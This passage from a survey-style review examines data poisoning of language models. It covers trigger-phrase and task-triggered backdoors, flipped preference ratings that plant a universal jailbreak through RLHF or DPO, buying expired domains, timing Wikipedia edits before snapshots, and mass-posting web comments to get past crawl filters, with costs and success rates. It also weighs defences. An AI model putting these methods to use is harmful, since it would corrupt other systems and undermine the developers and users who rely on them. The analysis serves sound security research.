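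With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training set, a model with 3 billion parameters got 92.8% of these texts wrong. Its accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. The paper's abstract describes giving phrases a negative slant, but the main experiments gave them a positive one. In one test with a negative slant, the error rate was 81%.

Wrong labels make this attack stronger. If a text insulting a film is labelled "positive", the insult can't explain the label, so training puts more weight on the film's name. When Wan and colleagues used only correctly labelled examples, 100 of them produced a 55.6% error rate and 400 produced 77.6%. Checking the labels would not remove those examples.

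In a second experiment, they tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared. The attack was much more effective when they spread the poisoned examples over more of the 756 training tasks. With 756 poisoned examples in only two tasks, scores on unfamiliar tasks fell by 10.6 points. A clean model lost 8.1 points on the same inputs, because inserting the phrase changes the text. With the same number of poisoned examples spread over 36 tasks, scores fell by 43 to 46 points.

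The effect of model size differed between the experiments. In the first, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many errors as the 770-million-parameter model. In the second, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0 points and the smallest lost 36.9.

### Ten examples and no trigger phrase

Wan and colleagues' attack takes effect only when an input contains the chosen phrase. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used the task as the trigger instead. For example, a poisoned model might mention Guatemala whenever a user asks for a poem, and behave normally otherwise.

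Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 open models from five families, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The training set had 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10 poisoned examples from a target task. They tried three target tasks: writing a poem from a title, writing a story around given facts, and expanding a short summary of an event into a story. The poisoned answers mentioned a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. In some runs the item was always the same, and in others it could be any member of a category, such as countries in Central America.

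The attack success rate here is the share of answers on the target task that contain the planted item. Across all models and 16 versions of the attack, it averaged 38.8% for poems, 22.0% for expanding summaries and 12.3% for writing stories around given facts. On the poem task, 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the version that worked best on them, and the highest rate was 91.5%. Ten examples can therefore be enough for a high success rate, but the rates above 70% come from choosing the best of 16 versions for each model. An attacker who can't test different versions should expect something closer to the averages.

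Mentioning a fixed item five times in each poisoned answer, instead of once, raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. Models could learn a category from very few instances. The ten poisoned examples for years contained seven different years, but the poisoned models wrote an average of 39 different ones, most of which were not in the poisoned data. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three they had seen.

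Spillover, the share of answers on other tasks that contained the planted item, averaged 0.47% and reached 6.6% in the worst case. Scores on three standard tests of general ability changed by an average of one percentage point, so a developer who relied on those tests would probably miss the attack.

Although only 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, that 1% included every example of the target task, because all the clean examples came from other tasks. Poisoning a rare phrase is similar, because the phrase hardly appears in clean data. A developer whose data included a few hundred clean poems would probably see a weaker effect.

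The training method also made a large difference. Most runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Sun and colleagues found an average success rate of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning, which trains all the parameters. They suggest that full fine-tuning dilutes the poisoned signal. But their full fine-tuning runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) that was a tenth of the LoRA rate. Wan and colleagues had found that cutting the learning rate tenfold was enough to reduce their own attack from 92.8% to 29.9%. The comparison therefore doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safe.

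### What a reward model learns from flipped ratings

Contractors who rate answers influence the assistant less directly. The developer usually assumes that ratings follow the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r, and the chance that a person prefers answer a to answer b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

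If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. Training the reward model finds scores that make the recorded ratings as likely as possible. If a share p of people prefer a, the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(p/(1−p)).

Suppose 90% of contractors prefer a polite refusal to a harmful answer. A reward model fitted to their ratings scores the refusal higher by ln 9, or about 2.20. If an attacker flips 20% of all ratings at random, the recorded share preferring the refusal falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and the gap shrinks to about 1.05. The reward model still scores the refusal higher. If the attacker instead flips only the ratings for prompts that contain a trigger, the gap becomes −2.20 on those prompts and stays at 2.20 everywhere else. If the trigger appears in 0.5% of the prompts, the attacker has to flip only 0.5% of the ratings.

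The trigger can also be a topic. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that swaps the preferred and rejected answers only in comparisons about a chosen topic. The reward model then scores answers on that topic incorrectly. The attack suits a contractor who can't edit prompts, because ordinary prompts already contain the topic.

The developer next uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. If this worked perfectly, it would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. With β = 1 and two answers that start equally likely, the clean ratings would make the refusal 9 times as likely as the harmful answer. The random flips would reduce that to 2.8 times, and the targeted flips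 would make the harmful answer 9 times as likely as the refusal whenever the trigger appeared. A smaller β would increase all of these ratios.

### From the reward model to the assistant

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested how closely real training follows this calculation. They wanted a backdoor that would make an assistant comply with any harmful request containing a secret word. They added the word to some prompts in Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons and swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They then trained reward models and assistants based on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, an open model from Meta.

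The table shows how often the smaller reward model scored the safer of two answers higher.

| Poisoned comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% (about 212) | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model. For both model sizes, however, the backdoor appeared in the final assistant only when Rando and Tramèr poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if they ran the reinforcement learning for two passes over the data instead of one, although the backdoor was weaker. It was also enough if they limited the attack to a single topic, murder, but that backdoor had little effect on other topics.

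One reason for the difference is that the attacker can't choose or rate the answers used in reinforcement learning, because the assistant writes new ones and the reward model scores them. If the assistant nearly always refuses harmful requests, it seldom produces the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model would score highly, so training has little to reinforce. A larger share of poisoned data puts more triggered prompts into this stage and gives harmful answers a clearer advantage. Rando and Tramèr expect both effects to help the backdoor develop.

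The accuracy figures fit part of this explanation. With 0.5% poison, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, which is closer to chance than to a reversal. But its accuracy hardly changed between 4% and 5% poison, while the backdoor appeared in the assistant only at 5%. A developer therefore can't predict from the reward model's accuracy alone whether an attack will reach the assistant.

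Rando and Tramèr think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker. Their experiment also favored the attacker, because the same contractor wrote each prompt and rated the answers, nobody checked the ratings, and the developer reused the prompts for reinforcement learning. Anthropic had also collected its data by having the same contractor write the prompt and rate the answers. Giving these tasks to different people would stop a lone contractor from both adding a trigger and rewarding the response to it.

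Reinforcement learning was robust to small amounts of poisoned data, but it also made a successful backdoor more general. The assistants complied with triggered requests on topics absent from the poisoned data. When Rando and Tramèr used the same data for supervised fine-tuning alone, the backdoor didn't spread to new prompts in this way.

### Training directly on the ratings

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It relies on the same formula for the ideal assistant. If training multiplies an answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), apart from rescaling, then the score can be worked out from the probabilities: r equals β ln(π/π₀) plus a constant, where π is the answer's probability under the trained model and π₀ its probability under the starting model. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry model. The constant is the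 same for two answers to one prompt, so it cancels:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) − β ln(π(b)/π₀(b))).

Training then adjusts the assistant itself until these probabilities fit the ratings. The training data already includes the rated answers, so the assistant doesn't have to generate harmful ones. DPO might therefore seem much easier to poison.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that the share of comparisons an attacker must poison depends on how the attacker picks them. They used the same Anthropic data and a similar backdoor on three models with about 7 billion parameters. When they picked comparisons at random, they had to poison about 4% to 5% of them for the attack to work on DPO, roughly the same as for reinforcement learning.

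They then trained a model on the clean data and poisoned the comparisons where that model most strongly agreed with the original rating. This reduced the amount of poison needed to 0.5%. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 2's answers averaged 3.42 with 0.5% selected poison after five passes over the data, compared with 3.43 with 4% random poison and 2.26 with 0.5% random poison. After only two passes, the average with selected poison was 2.09, hardly different from the result with random poison. Rando and Tramèr had tried a similar selection on their reward models and found little benefit.

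A contractor who rates only the comparisons they are given can't choose from the whole dataset, so the 0.5% figure applies to someone who can edit the finished collection. That person would also need a model similar to the developer's. The comparisons most useful to an attacker for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral and Gemma, which shared 22% of theirs.

Attacks without a trigger were much harder. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip about 25% of the ratings to make a model more harmful in general, even when they chose carefully which ratings to flip, and they call this impractical. The attack would be harder still if the developer had several people rate each comparison.

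These experiments cover only a few models, and vulnerability varies greatly between models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO. In one attack, they rewrote the preferred answer in 3% of the comparisons to mention a particular company or political subject, and added a short everyday question to the prompt as the trigger. This attack requires control over the answers as well as the ratings. The trigger raised the frequency of the planted mention by 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable one. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less vulnerable in others.

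The choice of trigger mattered just as much. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the attack raised mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 points when the trigger was the everyday question, but by 96.6 points when it was a word that didn't fit the conversation. A developer who tests a model against only one trigger could badly misjudge its resistance.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose linearly with the rate. Their equation for Llama 3 and Tesla gives mentions in about 0.25% of answers with 1% poison, 4.5% with 3% poison and 78% with 5% poison, so most of the increase comes between 3% and 5% poison. The small effect at low rates conflicts with their conclusion that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically.

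A second attack swapped the ratings in 5% of another dataset to make the model worse in one respect when the trigger appeared. Helpfulness fell much more than honesty did. The researchers repeated this type of attack on one model with five training methods that learn directly from comparisons. Quality fell least with IPO, by an average of 22.7 points, compared with 30.0 for DPO and 28.6 for rDPO, a variant designed to cope with noisy ratings. As with support vector machines, correcting for random errors gave little protection against deliberate ones.

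Some backdoors extend to triggers the attacker never used. Fu and colleagues poisoned comparisons whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025, and left those with 2022 or 2023 clean. The trained models also gave worse answers when the year was 2026 or 2027, but not when it was 2020 or 2021. *GREAT* (2025) studies the same problem with triggers based on emotion instead of a fixed phrase. A developer who finds and blocks the exact trigger in the poisoned data might therefore leave related ones working.

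More recent work suggests that models trained with DPO also learn a preference more reliably than they act on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons favoured answers that criticised AI, and the trigger was any prompt on an AI-related subject. The trained models learned to give the poisoned answer a higher probability than the rejected one, but they expressed the planted opinion much less reliably when they wrote their own answers to new prompts.

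The paper's suggested explanation is that DPO rewards a relative preference. Suppose a poisoned answer has a probability of one in 100,000 and the rejected answer one in 1,000. If training lowers the rejected answer's probability to one in a million, the model ranks the poisoned answer higher but still almost never writes either. Removing the reward model therefore doesn't guarantee that a poisoned rating will affect what users see.

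Some newer training methods use no human ratings. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example in mathematics. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports that a small amount of poisoned data at this stage can also plant a backdoor that bypasses a model's refusals.

### The smallest number of flips

Theorists have recently studied how few ratings an attacker who knew the whole dataset would need to flip. Kusaka and colleagues study a reward model that scores each answer with a weighted sum of features. Many different sets of flips can produce the same weights, so the attacker can look for the smallest set.

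If a reward model's only feature is answer length and the attacker wants it to favour long answers, flipping one comparison between answers that differ by 300 words has the same effect as flipping three between answers that differ by 100 words. Kusaka and colleagues apply this idea to any existing attack, using optimisation to look for another that gets the same result with fewer flips. The reduction is largest when the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features. Their proofs assume the attacker can change the probability of each rating continuously, but a real contractor can only flip a rating or leave it, so the reduction may be smaller in practice.

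In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) derive a lower bound on the number of flipped comparisons needed to attack DPO in a similarly simplified model. Flipping a given comparison pushes the parameters in the same direction and by the same amount, whatever their current values. To reach the parameters they want, attackers have to choose flips whose combined push cancels the pull of the clean data at those parameters. If G is the size of that pull, the attack needs at least G/(2β) flips, or 500 when β = 0.1 and G = 100.

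The pull is a sum over the clean comparisons, so if they all work against the attacker's goal, doubling the dataset roughly doubles the minimum. Yang and colleagues also cite a proof by Nika and colleagues (2025) that an attacker who adds new comparisons must add a number proportional to the size of the original dataset. But clean comparisons unrelated to the attacker's goal add little to the pull, so attacks on prompts with a rare feature can succeed without a proportional increase in poisoned comparisons, as they can in pretraining.

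Finding the best set of flips is computationally hard in general, so Yang and colleagues propose two approximate searches. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses one to test defences and reports that the selected flips move DPO substantially away from its result on clean data. Such a search needs the whole dataset. Someone who publishes preference data for others to download would have it.

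## Getting poisoned text and images into public data sources

An attacker can sometimes poison pretraining data just by controlling what some public websites contain when developers collect their data, without a contractor's job or a copy of the dataset. How hard that is depends on how the developers put the dataset together.

### Link lists, snapshots and crawls

Some datasets exist only as lists of links. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, and Carlini and colleagues mention privacy and copyright as further reasons for leaving them out. CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images and captions, is also a list of links, according to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

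Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead offers regular snapshots of the whole encyclopedia. A snapshot doesn't change after publication, so any vandalism in it stays there even after an editor has repaired the live page.

Most pretraining text comes from general crawls, in which a program saves the pages it finds across the web. The usual source is Common Crawl, a public archive of such pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, the pretraining data for the open Olmo 3 models, and all of the documents in two other public datasets, FineWeb and DCLM. Developers extract the main text from each page, then remove pages in unwanted languages, near-duplicates and text that looks low-quality.

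### Buying expired domains

After a publisher indexes a website in a list of image links and captions, someone who gains control of the site can replace its images. People who then use the list download the new images with the original captions. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and later users see different content at the same address.

An attacker can take over a website's address without breaking into the site. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying for them, and anyone can then buy them. In 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked every domain in ten image datasets to see which had expired and were for sale. At 2023 prices, controlling 0.01% of the images in any of these datasets cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images.

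The table shows what $1,000 would have bought in six of the datasets. The shares are minimums, and the numbers of images are calculated from them.

| Dataset | Release | Images on expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
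| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 600 |

The oldest lists had the largest share of expired links, but an attacker could take over far more images for the same money in the large recent ones. Even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

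The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains. To find out whether people were still downloading them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests for images, without serving any. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months. This is probably an undercount, because they ignored anyone who requested less than 90% of a dataset's images on their domains.

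They also tested how much damage an attacker could do without changing the captions. To make CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with descriptions, mistake a particular picture for an apple, an attacker can buy cheap domains whose images already have captions containing "apple" and serve the picture at those addresses. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images for each target, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model gave the wrong label to six of ten target pictures. A similar attack made an image generator's safety filter classify nine of ten harmless pictures as explicit. These rates are rough because they come from a single trained model and twenty targets, but they show that fixed captions offer little protection. Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had already used the attack.

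### Checking downloads against a hash

As a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend that publishers add a cryptographic hash of each image to the list. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same fingerprint. The user's download program computes each image's fingerprint and discards the image if its fingerprint doesn't match the one in the list. This catches any image replaced after the publisher computed the hash, but not one replaced earlier.

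The check also rejects harmless changes. Websites often resize or re-encode their images, and either changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M from 2018 and downloaded the dataset again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. A user who enforced the check would have lost 1.8 million available images, even if none had been poisoned.

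Perceptual hashes, which are meant to stay the same when an image changes only slightly, would keep more of the data. But an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues don't consider them a real defence.

Six of the datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now come with SHA-256 hashes: Conceptual Captions 3M, Conceptual 12M and four LAION datasets. They also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check hashes. CommonPool's list also has a SHA-256 hash for every image. *DataComp* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes these hashes as a safeguard against poisoning.

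Publishing hashes doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but among the six most popular download scripts for each, Carlini and colleagues found only one that could verify them. LAION-400M's publishers made the check optional because many users would rather keep the data it would reject. Three large datasets released after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no hashes.

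The paper's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where a standard protection is missing, and so reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that the protection had been missing from every large dataset of the previous decade. Both points seem right. The protection is old and well understood, but using it loses enough data that developers have a reason not to.

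### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

Editors revert most vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random time probably won't last until the next snapshot. In frontrunning, the attacker predicts when the snapshot program will copy an article and edits it shortly before.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the English Wikipedia, it produced a snapshot twice a month. Copying all the articles took nearly a day, but the program copied them in the same order and at a similar pace each time. If it copied an article 14 hours into one snapshot, it would copy that article about 14 hours into the next. Most of the researchers' predictions of when an article would be copied were within 30 minutes of their best later estimate of the true time, which was itself uncertain by up to about half an hour on average.

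They combined these predictions with 18 months of records on how quickly editors reverted unwanted changes. A malicious edit fails if it comes after the program has copied the article, or if an editor reverts it before then. The expected success rate is the average, over all articles, of

P(no reversion before the copy) × (1 if the edit is in time, 0 if it is too late).

An attacker who edits earlier is less likely to miss the snapshot, but gives editors more time to notice the edit. With the best timing, the success rate was 6.5%.

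Carlini and colleagues conclude that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia's articles, but the attacker would have to edit every article to do so. For a smaller attack, the 6.5% is more useful as the chance that one well-timed edit gets into the snapshot. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,850 edits, and Wikipedia might limit or block the accounts long before then. The real success rate could be higher, because the estimate uses pessimistic assumptions about timing and allows only one attempt per article. Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia, so nobody knows how well the calculation matches a real attempt.

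Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English ones do. Wikipedia has become less important in English datasets. It supplied over 75% of the training words for BERT, an early language model from Google, but only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues.

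### Shuffled and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia could delay each snapshot and apply trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. They estimate that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of reverted edits that editors catch in time from 50% to 90%. An attacker could still choose articles that few people watch, or introduce errors that look correct to an editor.

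Another option is to copy the articles in random order, so that attackers can't predict when the program will reach a particular one. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism, so if the copying were spread over a 24-hour period, a malicious edit would be live for about a tenth of that period. Carlini and colleagues conclude that random order would keep out roughly 90% of such edits.

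That leaves about 10%, more than the paper's 6.5% estimate for frontrunning without any defence. The two numbers aren't really comparable, because the 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate and a minority of slow reversions pulls the 2.5-hour average up. So the paper's figures don't show how much random order would help, though the case for a waiting period is clearer.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but its later plans don't mention either remedy. In January 2026, it decided to end its mid-month snapshots and replace some of its main files with a new type of export (Wikimedia, 2026), which its download page now recommends. According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the new exports come from a central data table instead of the old copying process and are meant to make the service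 more dependable.

These changes may make frontrunning harder anyway, because monthly snapshots give an attacker half as many chances and the published timing method may not work on files from the new system. But Wikimedia said it had no plan to replace the old system for one widely used file, which contains articles and a few related kinds of page. Anyone who trains on that file may still be exposed to the original attack.

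### Comments on other people's pages

With a general crawl, the attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will end up using. Graf and colleagues studied an attacker who makes up for this with volume, by using automated tools to post comments on large numbers of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a planted comment reaches a training set as

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives extraction) × P(page survives filtering),

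where each probability applies only to what has passed the earlier stages.

To estimate how many pages have comments, the researchers searched 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release for signs of comment software and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced the existing comments in saved copies of such pages with their own short questions and answers, and ran a standard program that extracts the main text. The program kept 71.9% of the planted comments and discarded the rest along with menus and other page elements.

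Finally, they applied the filters used for Dolma 3. Rules on matters such as length, repetition and unusual symbols let through 28.8% of the remaining pages. Tests for English text let through 40.4% of those, and a trained quality classifier let through 47.1% of what was left. Multiplying the three gives about 5.5%. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference. The overall estimate is therefore

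0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. To get that many into the training set, an attacker would have to try about 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. Most of these attempts would fail immediately because 96.6% of pages have no comments. An attacker who skipped those pages would have to post only about 250/(0.719 × 0.055), or 6,300 comments, which is a small number for an automated campaign.

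This calculation leaves out several obstacles. The 3.4% includes pages where visitors need an account to comment. In a separate count by Graf and colleagues, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment software, or 23%, allowed posting without one. An attacker restricted to such pages would have to search about 820,000 pages to find enough of them, but would need to post the same number of comments if these pages survived filtering as often as the others. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some comments. The estimate also doesn't account for the chance that Common Crawl won't return to a page after the attacker posts, because the sample consists of pages it had already collected.

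Graf and colleagues tested comments on private copies of WordPress, the most common comment software, because posting on real websites could have harmed the sites and their users. They confirmed that the comments appeared in the downloaded pages and in the extracted text. Since they didn't post on any real sites, the later stages of the estimate are better supported than the first.

Once a comment is on a page, its wording seems to have little effect on whether the page passes the filters. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model rewrite planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but this didn't significantly improve survival. The filters evaluate the page as a whole, so a few dozen words at the bottom of a good article are usually kept or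 removed with it. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers extract comments separately and filter them more strictly.

They also compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of Dolma 3 to argue that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contains. This is true only if someone comments on every page in the crawl that allows comments. In practice, an attacker would reach a tiny fraction of those pages, though 6,300 comments might still be enough for a backdoor.

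Buying advertisements would probably not get an attacker's text into Common Crawl, even though the advertisements can appear on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Advertising networks usually fill a slot only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves pages without running them. In 92.9% of cases, the saved page contained only an empty placeholder.

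They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the ad slots now filled, but usually with a frame from another website, whose contents don't become part of the page's own text. Only 5.6% of the slots put any text into the page, and none of it came from an advertiser. It was all links that Google had generated automatically and stray program code. The result applies to ads that networks place automatically, not to sponsored articles, which a site publishes as part of its own text.

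### What the filters let through

The 5.5% in Graf and colleagues' estimate comes from one open set of filters, and other developers use different ones. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, reproduced the filtering for several public datasets and tested it on text from Poison Fountain. This web service generates faulty text and code for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. Three annotators checked a sample of 158 texts from the service and found errors such as invented facts or broken logic in 69.6% of them.

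The table shows what share of each kind of text survived the filters. C4 is an older dataset, also built from Common Crawl.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The faulty text passed the FineWeb and C4 filters more often than ordinary pages did, but mainly because only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. Technical documentation is a fairer comparison, because most of the faulty text imitates it. FineWeb's filters removed genuine documentation even more often than the faulty text. No filter removed faulty text for being wrong, and most of what the filters removed failed a rule that most words must contain a letter.

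The differences between the columns also show how uncertain any single inclusion estimate is. If the rates for unfiltered pages applied to pages with comments, and the other two stages stayed the same, an attacker would have to try about 67,000 pages to get 250 documents past C4's filters and about 5 million to get them past DCLM's. Graf and colleagues' figure of 190,000 lies between these, and the number for a company with private filters could fall anywhere in this range or outside it.

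Formatting can affect whether text gets through filtering as much as the choice of filters does. Zhang and colleagues generated meaningless text in a page layout that passed FineWeb's filters 91.9% of the time. When they removed the punctuation at the ends of paragraphs, the pass rate fell to 16.4%.

Faulty code was the hardest material for the filters to catch. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 66.5% of the Poison Fountain code they checked, but 93.6% of the service's code passed the filters for StarCoder2, an open set of models for programming, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. But StarCoder2 is trained on such shared code, so someone would first have to upload the faulty code there.

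Zhang and colleagues also ran the poisoned data from three published attacks through the filters, including the preference data from Rando and Tramèr's backdoor. The share of poisoned data that passed the filters was always within 6.4 percentage points of the share for the same data without the poison.

These tests used reproduced filters, but Zhang and colleagues checked one of their estimates against a released dataset. They searched FineWeb for 36 archived pages from a website that generates endless nonsense to trap crawlers, and found one. Their version of FineWeb's filters had kept 3.0% of pages from that site, so about one of the 36 should have appeared. A single page is weak confirmation, but it shows that text of this kind can end up in the released dataset.

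### Poison after rewriting

Some developers also use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. To test how rephrasing affects poisoned text, Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had already passed the filters. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, rewrite each page paragraph by paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed almost everything that depended on unusual wording. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger, survived in 1.2% of documents. Exact repetitions of a question, meant to teach a model to reveal its instructions, survived in 1.0%. A third kind of poison paired a trigger with harmful answers. The harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, so most of the rewritten documents could no longer teach the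 model to connect the two.

Planted claims survived rewriting much more often. When the poison was a fluent statement that one company's products were better than another's, 65.3% of the rewritten documents still made the claim. The rewriting model was told to improve the language, not to check the facts, so a good paraphrase should keep the claim. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would need about 9,700 comments instead of about 6,300 for 250 claims to survive. This test used one model and one set of instructions, and a model told to leave out comments or doubtful claims might remove more.

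## Real attempts to influence training data

Researchers tested planted comments and faulty text on private copies of websites and datasets, but other people have put material on the open web in the hope that AI models will learn from it. Publishing the material poisons a model only if a developer trains on it and the training changes what the model produces. People who write about these campaigns often treat evidence for one of these steps as proof of all of them.

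### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, audited the network's influence on chatbots in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025). The full report, reposted by the AI Incident Database (2025), dates the network to April 2022, soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The sites target 49 countries in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced them to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

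Estimates of the network's output vary, but all are in the millions of articles. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, counted about 20,000 articles every 48 hours in a sample of the sites, or at least 3.6 million a year. DFRLab's *The Pravda network* describes a dashboard that recorded more than 3.7 million articles. Pulse-Z cites an Institute for Strategic Dialogue study that put the 2024 average at roughly 6,000 a day, or about 2.2 million for the year, before output rose to as many as 23,000 a day.

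Very few people read the network's sites and Telegram channels. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. This is the main reason to think the network's operators are writing for machines. Newport and Jankowicz defend this view in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (2025), and the American Sunlight Project calls the tactic "LLM grooming". John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI".

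Dougan's speech shows what he hoped for, but Viginum names TigerWeb, not Dougan, as the network's administrator. The network could also be publishing many articles that few people read just to look influential. Article counts are easy to inflate, and *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) points out that disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

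DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia contributors had repeatedly used Pravda sites as sources. Developers train on Wikipedia, so these citations give the network another possible route into training data. But the training data would include the contributor's sentence and perhaps a link, not the Pravda story, so the effect depends on what the contributor wrote.

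### Two audits of chatbots

NewsGuard chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked ten chatbots about each one in three ways. The "innocent" prompt was a neutral question about the claim, the "leading" prompt was a request for details worded as if the claim were true, and the "malign" prompt was an attempt to make the chatbot produce misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around its safeguards. Analysts then judged whether each of the 450 answers repeated the claim, refuted it or did neither.

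Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They asked 13 yes-or-no questions, each followed by a request for an explanation and a list of sources. Five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known claims (for example, that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine), and five were about details too obscure for reputable media to have debunked. They put each question to each chatbot four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, because a chatbot's answer can vary.

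| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Repeated the false claim | 151 (33.6%) | 21 (5.0%) |
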